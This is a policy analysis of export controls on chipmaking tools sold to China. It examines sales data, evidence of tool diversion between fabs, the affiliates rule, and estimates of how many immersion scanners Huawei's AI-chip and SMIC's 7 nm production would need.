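The figures are good enough to show broad trends, but they don't show where individual machines went. The companies' fiscal years end at different times, so "2024" covers a somewhat different twelve months for each. Committee staff converted euros and yen at fixed rates, accepted the companies' data without verifying it, and cite documents in their files that outsiders can't check. The total may also include equipment for foreign-owned fabs, because the committee describes it as revenue from chip facilities in China. The committee did not investigate whether any toolmaker had broken the law, and it alleges no violation.

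### Sales to restricted companies

The committee calls a Chinese company restricted if the company or a parent appears on any of three US lists: the Entity List, a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, and a Treasury list that limits investment. Only the Entity List restricts exports. Eight companies were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers, and five of them are restricted. The five are SMIC's Beijing company, the flash memory maker YMTC, and three chipmakers that the committee links to Huawei, SwaySure, PST and SiEn. The US didn't add those three to the Entity List until December 2024, so the toolmakers had made most of these sales before any restriction applied.

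In 2024 the five toolmakers sold about $5 billion of equipment to companies that were already restricted. ASML sold $2.98 billion of this and Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion. The three American toolmakers together sold $786 million, 56% less than in 2022. Over the same period, ASML and Tokyo Electron, whose sales US lists seldom restrict, together more than tripled their sales to such companies.

American companies could also sell to SMIC with a licence from Commerce, which often granted one. Two toolmakers whose records the committee examined filed 262 applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates between January 2021 and the end of 2024. Commerce approved 149, refused 27, returned 45 without a decision and still had 41 pending. The records don't show what the equipment was, but the committee thinks it was very likely not advanced.

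None of this measures advanced production, because SMIC is both China's largest maker of mature chips and its most advanced manufacturer, and tools sold to it could be used for either.

### From banned scanners to permitted ones

The committee's best-known figures give China's share of the lithography machines that ASML sold, counted in units. Dry scanners are deep ultraviolet machines that have no layer of water under the lens.

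| ASML machines | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry scanners | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography machines, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

According to McGuire, China bought 90 immersion scanners in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. China's share of ASML's 2024 sales was lower by revenue, at 36%, than by units, because the EUV machines that ASML sells elsewhere cost far more.

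Between 2023 and 2024, as Dutch licensing took effect, Chinese orders for two of ASML's newer immersion scanners, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, fell to zero, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Orders for the older NXT:1980i, which ASML could still sell to most Chinese fabs, nearly tripled.

This before-and-after comparison is convincing evidence that a country-wide control works on the machines it covers. Chinese demand for scanners was booming in 2024, so it is hard to think of another reason for orders of the best models to disappear. The increase in NXT:1980i orders is harder to interpret. Some buyers probably took the older model because they could no longer get a newer one. Others may have ordered it because they feared it would be restricted next, since the United States had already restricted some sales of it.

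China's share of dry scanners rose by 28 percentage points in two years, while its share of immersion scanners rose by 44 points. The Dutch rule gave fabs no reason to switch to dry scanners, which can't print the same layers as immersion scanners. Much of the growth in immersion purchases therefore probably has the same causes as the growth in dry ones. The comparison is crude, since advanced fabs need dry scanners too, and China's share also rises when customers in other countries buy less.

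The committee infers from a change in orders that China is stockpiling NXT:1980i scanners for advanced production, and writes that Chinese companies "could be diverting them" from mature fabs. McGuire says the scanners are almost certainly going mainly to China's leading chipmakers. Neither identifies a scanner that ASML delivered to a mature fab and that was later found in an advanced one.

### Lam Research's change of customers

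Lam Research, which makes etching and deposition tools, had a similar shift in sales, but among customers instead of products. The committee compared Lam's sales to companies already restricted at the time of purchase with its sales to all companies restricted by February 2025. The difference is Lam's sales to companies that the US restricted only after the purchase. The same calculation can be done for Tokyo Electron.

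| Share of revenue from China | Lam, 2023 | Lam, 2024 | Tokyo Electron, 2023 | Tokyo Electron, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies already restricted | 29% | 7% | 24.6% | 21.3% |
| Companies restricted later | 10% | 52% | 22.6% | 30.0% |
| Other companies | 61% | 41% | 52.8% | 48.7% |

Lam's sales to companies already under restriction fell by $900 million, while its sales to companies that the US restricted later rose by about $2.9 billion. The committee gives the rise as $2 billion, but that is the net change for both groups. The committee suspects that the new customers were replacing the old ones, though it says only that Lam "may have shifted" its sales.

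Tokyo Electron is a useful comparison because US law mostly left it free to keep supplying restricted companies. The share of its China revenue that came from companies restricted later also rose, by about 7 percentage points. Those companies were evidently building fabs and would have bought more from Lam anyway. But the same share rose by 42 points at Lam, and general expansion can hardly explain so large a difference. Much of it most likely arose because restrictions on one set of Chinese buyers led American companies to sell more to another.

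That still doesn't show that the second set bought on behalf of the first. Lam's finance chief, Douglas Bettinger, told investors in 2024 that a Chinese flash memory maker, perhaps Lam's largest customer, had been strong in 2022 and "went away in '23" after the restrictions. He described the growth that followed as "a different mix entirely", with almost no flash memory from Chinese companies. Patel and colleagues quote these remarks to show how quickly Lam recovered, but the remarks also bear on the committee's suspicion. A fab that makes working memory (DRAM) or processors can't take over a flash memory maker's production. The later group may also include CXMT, a DRAM maker that the Pentagon put on its list in January 2025. To the extent that Lam replaced a flash customer with DRAM and logic customers, its new sales were not the old customer's orders under another name.

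### Mature-chip expansion and buying ahead

Chinese companies had ordinary reasons to buy so much equipment, since they were rapidly building mature fabs. McGuire, who considers this expansion a danger in itself, cites a figure of almost 60% for China's share of the mature-chip fabs that began production worldwide between 2023 and 2025. Those fabs needed scanners, etchers and cleaning machines whether or not anyone planned to make AI processors. The NXT:1980i scanner, for example, is a sensible choice for a 28 nm line.

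Patel and colleagues found that companies also bought tools early because they expected tighter rules. A maker of car chips had as much reason to do this as a maker of processors, since a broad ban would cut off both.

Some toolmakers also told the committee that their customers outside China cut investment in 2023, which freed capacity to ship orders that Chinese customers had placed in 2021 and 2022. If so, part of the apparent surge was demand from before the October 2022 controls.

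Buying ahead and late deliveries are temporary, so sales should have fallen once they ended, whereas continued fab construction would keep sales up. ASML's recent results allow a partial test. China's share of its sales was still 42% in the third quarter of 2025, up from 27% in the second (Taipei Times, 2025). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said China was in "a very high cycle" that he expected to end. Chief executive Christophe Fouquet predicted a significant fall in Chinese sales for 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025). On the same quarter's investor call, the company attributed the expected fall to unusually strong earlier years and a shrinking backlog, as summarised in Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025).

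China's share of ASML's net sales fell to about 16% in the first half of 2026, though Reuters reported that Chinese fabs were still buying large numbers of the less advanced scanners. *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*, by Sterling, reports that in July ASML expected China to provide 20% of its revenue for the year, or around €9 billion. ASML still expected 20% in October. Fouquet said then that continued fab construction in China should support demand in 2027 and beyond, according to Zhang (2026), *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, in the Chinese state-run Global Times.

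China's share of ASML's sales has fallen from 36% to 20%, mostly because ASML's sales to everyone else have grown so much. ASML's sales to China were a little over €10 billion in 2024, if McGuire's dollar figure is converted at the committee's exchange rate, and €9 billion in 2026 would be only slightly less.

The 2026 figures therefore fit continued building much better than the idea that the earlier surge was only stockpiling or a backlog. Buyers may be stockpiling again, since Congress has been debating a ban on these scanners since April. *ASML 26Q3业绩爆表 光刻机供不应求扩产再提速* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, reports that ASML's revenue from mainland China more than doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. One quarter is weak evidence, because a few dozen scanners delivered in one quarter instead of another can produce a jump like that.

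Continued building could mean advanced fabs as well as mature ones. But the committee concedes that China's capacity for advanced logic chips has grown only a little since the US put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, which weakens its case. If most of the equipment sold since 2022 had gone to advanced lines, that capacity should have grown much faster, unless the fabs were short of something else. The simplest explanation is that most of it went to mature lines, as the buyers said it would.

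### Linked and neighbouring fabs

Even if most of the equipment China bought went elsewhere, advanced lines need only a small part of it, so diverting even a little could matter a great deal to them. There is much less evidence about where the tools ended up than about sales.

In October 2024, Patel and colleagues published satellite images of several pairs of fabs in which the US had listed one fab and not the other. Besides the two SMIC buildings joined by an overhead track, they identified a site across the street from PXW, an Entity List company that makes advanced logic chips. The site belonged to Pengjin High-Tech, a chip start-up working with gallium nitride, a material used mainly in power and radio electronics. Another unlisted fab in Shenzhen stood next to one of SMIC's.

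The images show that these buildings exist and are close together. Patel and colleagues infer that the fabs share equipment, and ask readers whether they believe that nothing crosses between the SMIC buildings. SMIC must have had a reason to build an automated track between the two factories, but the reason could have been to balance work between two mature lines, and satellite images can't show what the track carries. The inference is weaker for neighbouring fabs without a track, because chip factories cluster around the same power supplies, pure water, gases and skilled workers.

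Patel and colleagues also traced corporate ownership, which strengthens the evidence from the images. They estimated that a network of fabs around Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. That would have made the network the world's fourth-largest buyer. More than half of the equipment came from American companies. They also had to estimate which fabs belong to the network, because Huawei doesn't acknowledge owning most of them.

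The Select Committee's leaders named SwaySure, PST and SiEn in a letter to Commerce that same month, and Commerce added the three companies to the Entity List in December 2024. In doing so, it accepted that they were a security risk, but it did not publish proof that any particular tool had moved.

A year later, McGuire gave Congress a list of companies that he thought the US had still missed. It includes several fabs affiliated with Huawei, some of them across the street from fabs the US had already listed, and new SMIC fabs in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin. SMIC describes its new fabs as 28 nm projects, but McGuire writes that "evidence suggests" they are working well below 28 nm. His testimony doesn't set out that evidence, though as a former official he may know more than he can publish. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* lends him some support, reporting that SMIC is expanding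 plants in Beijing to make 7 nm and 14 nm chips. SMIC has several plants there, so these may not be the ones on McGuire's list.

McGuire's list also includes Huali, or HLMC, which he says is developing a 7 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner reported seven months after his testimony that SMIC is licensing its 7 nm process to Huali, which supports his claim. If Huali goes ahead, some of the tools it bought for mature chips could make advanced ones without being moved.

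### Upgrades to scanners already in China

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese fabs had improved the performance of their installed immersion scanners. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to OODA Loop's *China boosts AI chip output by upgrading older ASML machines*. The fabs reportedly used secondary-market parts and independent engineers because governments restrict the upgrades that ASML itself may carry out. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* names SMIC as one of the fabs.

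No one has published measurements from an upgraded scanner, so the size of any gain is unknown. The account is still plausible, because even a small improvement in overlay can reduce the number of defective chips in a fab that relies on multi-patterning. But Tom's Hardware notes that upgrades won't make these machines match EUV scanners, and it expects output to recover slowly.

If the reports are right, they weaken the legal distinction between models more than they support the claim about diversion. Regulators judge an NXT:1980i by its overlay when it is sold, but its owner may later improve that overlay. Controls on parts and services would be more relevant to such upgrades than a ban on further sales, though officials would struggle to tell a repair from an upgrade.

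### Applied Materials' sales to SMIC

The best-documented case of American tools reaching a restricted company involved no diversion. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, about $252 million for shipping ion implanters to China without a licence (BIS, 2026). BIS valued the machines at about $126 million, and the law caps the penalty at twice that value. The penalty is the second largest BIS has imposed.

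BIS's announcement did not name the customer, but *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026), a summary by the law firm Fenwick, identifies it as SMIC and reports 56 shipments. They went through Applied's South Korean subsidiary. Applied Materials (2026) says they took place from November 2020 to July 2022 and that it had misunderstood how the rules applied. BIS says the staff and executives responsible no longer work for the company.

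SMIC bought the tools openly and directly. The seller shipped without a licence, but it might well have received one, since ion implanters are used for both mature and advanced chips and Commerce often approved sales to SMIC in those years. The case therefore doesn't support the claim that mature fabs pass tools to advanced ones. It does show that enforcement can be slow even when the facts are simple. More than three years passed between the last shipment and the penalty, and the announcement doesn't mention any return of the machines.

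### Whether Chinese fabs amount to one customer

There is good evidence that certain groups of fabs and companies in China act as a single buyer. SMIC has physically linked a listed fab and an unlisted one, and the companies around Huawei share owners, sites and a customer. A government that allows a tool to be sold to one member of such a group should assume that the others can benefit from it. Patel and colleagues advise treating every fab in China as interchangeable, which is more than this evidence supports.

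There is almost no evidence on whether Chinese chipmakers outside these groups hand over their tools. Neither the Select Committee nor McGuire presents a case of an unrelated maker of power chips or sensors giving a tool to SMIC. Such a company would lose an expensive machine that it needs. The committee answers that all Chinese companies must cooperate with the Communist Party, with or without formal ties. The state may well be able to demand a tool, but that isn't evidence that it has demanded one.

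Immersion scanners are harder to move secretly than ion implanters or cleaning machines, because they need regular attention from ASML's engineers, who would probably notice if one had gone. American toolmakers have had no engineers at China's advanced fabs since 2022, so they would struggle to spot a machine there that they had sold to someone else. The committee recommends inspections and location tracking for tools that remain on sale. These would produce the evidence that is now missing and cost sellers much less than a ban.

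But inspections would not solve the problem of timing, where the record most strongly supports country-wide controls. The US put PXW on the Entity List in December 2022, but SwaySure and PST, which belong to the same subsidiary of Shenzhen's state assets agency, could keep buying most American tools for another two years. That delay supports McGuire's argument that officials can't update a list of names fast enough. And when a fab such as Huali changes what it makes, a tool that was harmless when it was sold may no longer be, and nobody can take it back.

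### The 50 percent affiliates rule

In September 2025 Commerce tried to address the timing problem without banning sales to all of China. Under its affiliates rule, any company at least half owned by a company on the Entity List would automatically face the same restrictions, as would any company at least half owned by that subsidiary. Officials would no longer have to find and name each subsidiary.

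The rule was in force for less than six weeks. BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025, ten days before McGuire gave Congress his list of missed affiliates. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the truce between the two governments. Unless BIS extends the suspension again, the rule will return in January. Until then, American companies may supply an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company much as they could before September 2025, provided they don't know that it makes advanced chips.

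If the rule returns, it would cover the new SMIC fabs in which SMIC owns at least half. These are probably the most important gap on McGuire's list. The rule would cover much less of Huawei's network, because the companies in it are mostly owned through the Shenzhen government rather than through Huawei. PXW and SwaySure, for example, are sister companies and neither owns the other, so listing PXW in 2022 would not have stopped sales to SwaySure even if the rule had existed. The rule also wouldn't cover CXMT's affiliates, because CXMT isn't on the Entity List.

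Owners can also avoid a 50% threshold by keeping their stakes just below it. The committee reports that Shenzhen's state assets agency may hold just under half of Honor, the phone maker it bought from Huawei in 2020. The committee wants a stricter rule for chip fabs that would cover any affiliate of a listed fab, whatever the size of the stake.

Either version would mainly restrict American companies. ASML and Tokyo Electron, which already made most of the sales to restricted companies in 2024, could keep supplying the same affiliates under Dutch and Japanese rules.

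## How many advanced chips the existing machines could make

In an April 2026 analysis for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres made the best-known public estimate of what China's existing immersion scanners could print. They call the analysis back-of-the-envelope. It doesn't account for scanners' idle time or convert the number of wafers into a number of working chips.

### From scanners to wafers

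ASML sold 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024, and about 90 of them went to China. A scanner rated at 275 wafers an hour would make 2.4 million exposures a year if it never stopped. From this, Fedasiuk and Torres conclude that the 90 machines could sustain "several million" 7 nm wafers. They don't show the final calculation, but 90 machines would make 216 million exposures a year, enough for 2.7 million wafers at 80 lithography steps each.

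Real scanners make fewer exposures than the theoretical maximum. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, suspected that ASML's rated speeds assume a low dose of light. They assumed that SMIC needs twice the dose and estimated a realistic speed of about 165 exposures an hour. If the scanner also loses a fifth of the year to maintenance, test wafers and waiting, it makes about 1.2 million exposures a year, half the theoretical maximum. A scanner that matched ASML's one-day record every day would make 1.7 million.

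The number of immersion exposures per wafer is less certain. It could be lower than 80, because that figure counts all lithography steps and a fab can print the coarse layers on dry scanners. Patel and colleagues counted just over 60 lithography layers in SMIC's 7 nm process, about 40 of them critical, and cautiously assigned 60 to immersion scanners. The number could also be higher than 80, because it isn't clear whether Fedasiuk and Torres' count already includes the repeated exposures of the dozen most critical layers. If it doesn't, and the fab exposes all twelve layers four times, the total is about 115.

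| | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures per scanner per year | 1.7 million | 1.2 million | 0.8 million |
| Immersion exposures per 7 nm wafer | 40 | 60 | 115 |
| Wafers per scanner per year | 42,500 | 20,000 | 7,000 |
| Wafers per year from 90 scanners | 3.8 million | 1.8 million | 0.6 million |

"Several million" is therefore possible only towards the favourable end of the range. But even 600,000 wafers is a lot by the standards of China's AI-chip makers.

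### From wafers to AI chips

IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C processors in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. A 910C contains two dies of about 665 mm² each. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the 910C's successor, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm² each, and thinks Huawei shrank them to improve yield as it came to rely on SMIC instead of TSMC. Huawei gave up some performance in return. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that, on Huawei's roadmap, its next chip for 2026 was less powerful than its best chip at the time.

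A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies of area A (in mm²) that fit on a 300 mm wafer:

dies per wafer ≈ (π × 150²) / A − (π × 300) / √(2A)

The second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge, leaving about 80 dies of 665 mm² or 143 of 400 mm² per wafer. Reported yields for the 910C range from 20% to a target of 60%. If defects fall at random, the same defect rates would give the 400 mm² die yields of 38% to 74%.

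| Defect rate | Yield, 665 mm² die | Wafers for 1.6 million good dies | Yield, 400 mm² die | Wafers for 1.6 million good dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 100,000 | 38% | 29,000 |
| Middle | 40% | 50,000 | 58% | 19,000 |
| Low | 60% | 33,000 | 74% | 15,000 |

China bought about 90 scanners in 2024 alone. With the larger die and middle values for the other inputs, Huawei's target would occupy two or three scanners for a year. The requirement rises to about 14 scanners for a year if every input is unfavourable, and falls to one scanner for under five months if every input is favourable.

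Die size affects the middle result most. Switching from the 665 mm² die to the 400 mm² one cuts the number of wafers needed by about 60%, because more dies fit on each wafer and a larger share of them work. Halving the yield doubles the number of scanners needed, and raising the exposure count from 60 to 115 nearly doubles it. The scanner's speed matters less. No plausible combination of these values brings the number of scanners needed close to 90.

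Huawei's plans have grown since Bloomberg's report. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, consistent with a figure reported by the Wall Street Journal. Each processor uses two dies, so Huawei would need 3 million. For the mix of models Epoch AI expects, SMIC would need roughly 40,000 to 90,000 wafers to make them. This estimate excludes packaging losses and assumes Huawei uses none of the dies it had already obtained from TSMC. Even the high end of the range is no more than the unfavourable case above.

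### Other work for the same scanners

Fedasiuk and Torres present the number of scanners already in China as a reason to stop selling it more. For the next year or two, that number is better evidence that a ban on sales alone would have little effect on AI chip production. The obvious objection is that those scanners are already in use for orders other than Huawei's.

@lithos_graphein's estimate of about 350 immersion scanners in China is plausible. McGuire puts Chinese purchases at 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022, and China bought 45% of ASML's immersion scanners in 2023. ASML shipped 131 worldwide in 2025, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*. ASML's annual report, in *Financial performance*, says its DUV business in China was stronger than expected that year but doesn't give China's share of immersion units. If that share was between 33%,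 China's share of revenue according to Caixin Global (2026), and 70%, its share of immersion units in 2024, China bought 43 to 92 in 2025. If worldwide sales in 2023 were similar to those in 2024, China bought roughly 220 to 280 machines from 2021 through 2025. Earlier purchases could account for the rest. Some of the scanners are in foreign-owned fabs, where SMIC can't use them.

Phone processors take a larger number of advanced wafers than AI chips do. If Huawei made 50 million phone processors a year, each the size of the Kirin 9030, it would need about 135,000 wafers at the middle defect rate. That is nearly three times as many as the 1.6 million AI dies would take. The stacked Kirin 9050 Pro has two dies, so it would need about twice as many wafers, but even that would take only about 13 scanners.

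Memory and mature chips must occupy most of the fleet. SemiAnalysis expected the memory maker CXMT to reach 300,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. If each wafer took 20 immersion exposures, a guess that only illustrates the scale, that output would occupy 60 scanners. SMIC's mature lines are also busy. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that in the third quarter the AI boom brought SMIC more orders for power, specialty memory and controller chips than it had expected.

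Moving a scanner from a 28 nm line to a 7 nm line would therefore lose SMIC sales and leave some of its customers short of chips. The Chinese government could decide that AI processors are worth those losses and shortages. A ban on new scanners would force that choice earlier, but this effect is much weaker than stopping production of the processors.

Finer processes also need more scanner time per wafer. Patel and colleagues estimated that making 5 nm chips without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55–60%, but the total cost of processing a wafer by only about 20%. If each wafer needed 90 immersion exposures instead of 60, a scanner could support about 13,000 wafers a year instead of 20,000. The lower yield of a new process would probably reduce chip output more.

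Scanners wear out too, but only slowly while their owners can still get parts and maintenance.

China would need a large part of the scanner fleet only if it wanted to make far more AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 output will be equivalent to 23 million H100s, a processor Nvidia introduced in 2022. An Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with high-bandwidth memory, does roughly half the work of an H100, so China would need 46 million of them, with 92 million dies, to match Nvidia on paper. In the middle case, those dies would take 1.1 million wafers and about 56 scanners. In the unfavourable case, they would take about 240 scanners, which China couldn't spare without giving up much of its other chip production. A ban on new scanners would directly limit AI-chip output in that case.

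### Why estimates of China's AI-chip output differ

Published estimates differ by a factor of four for 2025 and a factor of five for 2026. Much of the difference comes from counting different things.

| Year | Estimate | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 200,000 | US government | Ascend processors |
| 2025 | About 300,000 | Bloomberg | 910C only, implied by its 2026 figure |
| 2025 | 805,000 | SemiAnalysis | All Ascend models, including 653,000 910Cs |
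| 2025 | 800,000 | Epoch AI | All Ascend models |
| 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | SemiAnalysis | 910Cs that Chinese-made HBM could support |
| 2026 | 600,000 | Bloomberg | Huawei's target for the 910C |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | Epoch AI | All Ascend models, with memory from any source |

SemiAnalysis called the government's estimate of 200,000 "significantly off the mark". Its own count of 800,000 for 2025 includes processors that Huawei assembled from a stock of more than 2.9 million TSMC dies, which it had obtained in violation of export controls. Fedasiuk and Torres say most of the processors shipped in 2025 came from that stock, so SMIC would have supplied fewer than 400,000 of them. If the government counted only chips from Chinese fabs, the two estimates are much closer.

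The estimates for the 910C are harder to reconcile. Bloomberg's sources said that making 600,000 in 2026 would roughly double 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 for 2025. That is less than half of SemiAnalysis's figure of 653,000. Both figures date from around September 2025, before the year ended, and neither comes from published company accounts.

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI have different totals for 2026, but similar estimates of how many processors could be made with Chinese-made HBM. SemiAnalysis expected enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 processors, and Epoch AI estimates 240,000. Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million also includes 750,000 of the 950PR, a version that uses slower memory instead of HBM, 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and another 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM. Epoch AI inferred its smuggling figures from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue,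 and calls them speculative.

China also gains less computing power than the number of processors suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the 1.5 million Ascends have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, was aiming for 500,000 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. JP Morgan expected SMIC to supply it with 300,000 to 350,000 large chips, 3DTested reported. If Cambricon's die sizes and yields matched Huawei's, making even 500,000 would require only one or two more scanners.

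### Memory

SemiAnalysis considers HBM the main limit on China's AI processors. It calculated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 instead of 805,000. For 2026, it estimated more than 5 million instead of 300,000. In trade talks with the United States, China asked for looser controls on HBM but not for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. That request fits SemiAnalysis's view, though Beijing may also have left out lithography because it expected a refusal.

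China has so far depended on foreign HBM. Chinese companies had bought 13 million stacks by SemiAnalysis's count, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of US controls in December 2024 and the date they took effect. Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026.

More immersion scanners would do little to relieve this shortage soon, even though DRAM production needs them. Epoch AI calculates from SemiAnalysis's forecasts that CXMT will devote only 8.6% of its DRAM wafers to HBM in 2026. CXMT has plenty of DRAM, but it has lacked the tools to turn more of it into HBM, and it needs time to raise its yield. It also has a commercial reason to keep making ordinary DRAM, which brings in money during a worldwide memory shortage.

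Denying China the tools for making through-silicon vias would reduce its AI-chip output sooner than denying it another NXT:1980i, although a rule based on nodes would treat these tools as mature. The US controls Lam Research's etch tools for these vias, but Tokyo Electron can still sell its own, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis also reports that CXMT can buy leading equipment for the vias from Japanese suppliers, and thinks well-aimed sanctions could slow CXMT's conversion to HBM "massively".

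Controls on bonding machines are less promising. The US restricts HBM3 bonders from the South Korean company Hanmi, but SemiAnalysis says chipmakers can run older bonders more slowly at little extra cost. Huawei has also partly worked around the memory shortage with the 950PR, which has as much memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth. This makes it better suited to reading a prompt than to generating text in response.

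### Wafers, yield and packaging

There is also evidence of a shortage in logic production. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity as a more immediate constraint than China's ability to design chips. SemiAnalysis had forecast that by the end of 2025, SMIC would no longer limit production of Huawei's Ascend chips. Both could be right if Huawei gets most of the wafers it wants and other designers compete for the rest.

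The shortage of 7 nm wafers may have causes other than a shortage of scanners. SMIC may have scanners in the wrong buildings, too few clean rooms, or too few etch, deposition and inspection tools. McGuire says SMIC South, which houses China's largest 7 nm line, is completely cut off from US technology but still receives tools and maintenance from allied countries. Most of the missing etch and deposition tools can be used to make both older and advanced chips. If SMIC can't replace them, an American machine that reached it through a fab that makes older chips could add more to its output than another scanner would.

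Better inspection could help most, because it raises the yield. An increase from 40% to 60% would give SMIC 50% more good dies from the same number of wafers and exposures. Older inspection tools would help less than newer, more sensitive ones.

SMIC also takes about eight months to go from starting a wafer to a packaged Ascend chip, compared with three at TSMC for similar nodes, according to a JP Morgan estimate reported by Tom's Hardware. This delays the first output from new capacity, and engineers wait longer to see whether a change to a step improved yield. A long cycle doesn't lower the number of chips a full production line delivers each month.

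Packaging looks like the least serious of the limits for now. Chinese companies have decades of experience assembling chips, and Epoch AI finds that US controls don't cover most of the machines for aligning and bonding wafers. It assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages work. SMIC's processes are improving slowly, so Huawei will have to put more and larger dies in each package, which could lower that share.

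### Capacity plans to 2028

SMIC doesn't publish its advanced capacity, so the figures for its planned capacity are outside estimates. The table combines SemiAnalysis's forecasts for SMIC and for CXMT's HBM production with the scanner requirements calculated above. SemiAnalysis calls its SMIC figures conservative.

| End of year | SMIC, 7 nm and below (wafers a month) | Scanners needed, middle case | Scanners needed, unfavourable case | CXMT, HBM (wafers a month) |
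|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45,000 | 27 | 77 | 5,000 |
| 2026 | 60,000 | 36 | 103 | 30,000 |
| 2027 | 80,000 | 48 | 137 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | No estimate | | | 100,000 |

SMIC's growth between 2025 and 2027 would require about 21 more scanners in the middle case and 60 in the unfavourable one. Chinese companies bought more than that in 2024. If the MATCH Act's deadline for allies falls in May 2027, SMIC will probably have received most of the scanners it needs for this growth before any ban takes effect.

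Once fully running, Huawei's own fabs could produce more than SMIC's comparable lines do now, according to Tom's Hardware. If they matched SMIC's 80,000 wafers a month, the two companies together would need about 96 scanners in the middle case and 274 in the unfavourable one. Using 274 would leave too few scanners for China's memory and mature fabs, so new purchases would matter again.

Logic production may again become the main limit on AI-chip output around 2028. Epoch AI expects that as CXMT makes more HBM, Huawei will be limited less by memory and more by the weakness of each chip. Huawei could respond by pairing more computing power with each gigabyte of memory, but then it would need more logic wafers. Its Ascend 970, due in late 2028, will probably also use SMIC's N+4 process, which needs more multi-patterning. A ban on older immersion scanners could therefore limit AI-chip output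 a few years after 2027, even if it had little effect that year, provided China still couldn't make enough scanners of its own.

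## What happened when supply was cut, and how fast China can replace the tools

A ban on older scanners would matter less if Chinese companies could soon make their own. Some Chinese chipmakers have already had to manage without foreign suppliers. The memory start-up Fujian Jinhua lost nearly all of its suppliers in 2018, and YMTC and SMIC's most advanced fabs lost their American ones in late 2022. Each lost many kinds of tool at once and faced other upheavals in the same years, so these cases don't show what losing just one kind of machine would do.

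### Fujian Jinhua, 2018

Jinhua built a $6 billion plant in south-eastern China to make DRAM. By October 2018 its pilot line was producing 5,000 usable wafers a month, and the company was within months of starting full production, planned at 60,000 a month, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018). On 30 October the US put Jinhua on the Entity List. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd (Jinhua) to the Entity List* (2018) required suppliers to get a licence before sending Jinhua anything under US jurisdiction, and officials would refuse by default.

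Applied Materials' engineers left the same day, and Lam Research and KLA recalled theirs. ASML's engineers abandoned their work on a second production line and left within days, although the Netherlands had imposed no such restriction. Deliveries stopped, which halted the expansion. The Beijing toolmaker Naura kept shipping equipment but couldn't supply scanners.

Jinhua blamed the listing for wrecking its production plans, Air Freight News reported. But it also lost the help of the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, which had supplied its process technology and suspended their joint research on 31 October. The US Justice Department had also accused Jinhua of stealing trade secrets from Micron. A judge did not acquit the company until more than five years after the listing, according to Bloomberg. Jinhua had never mass-produced a chip, so it would have struggled without UMC even if every machine had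 arrived.

The project partly survived. The chip industry's leading trade association later warned that Jinhua had become part of Huawei's network of fabs. *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an article in the journal American Affairs, lists Jinhua among the memory makers that will raise production this year.

### YMTC, since 2022

Analysts warned in November 2018 that YMTC might be next. In 2019 the company began removing American technology from its supply chain, and more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full-time. When the US issued its October 2022 rules and added YMTC to the Entity List that December, the company was already mass-producing flash memory and had spent three years preparing.

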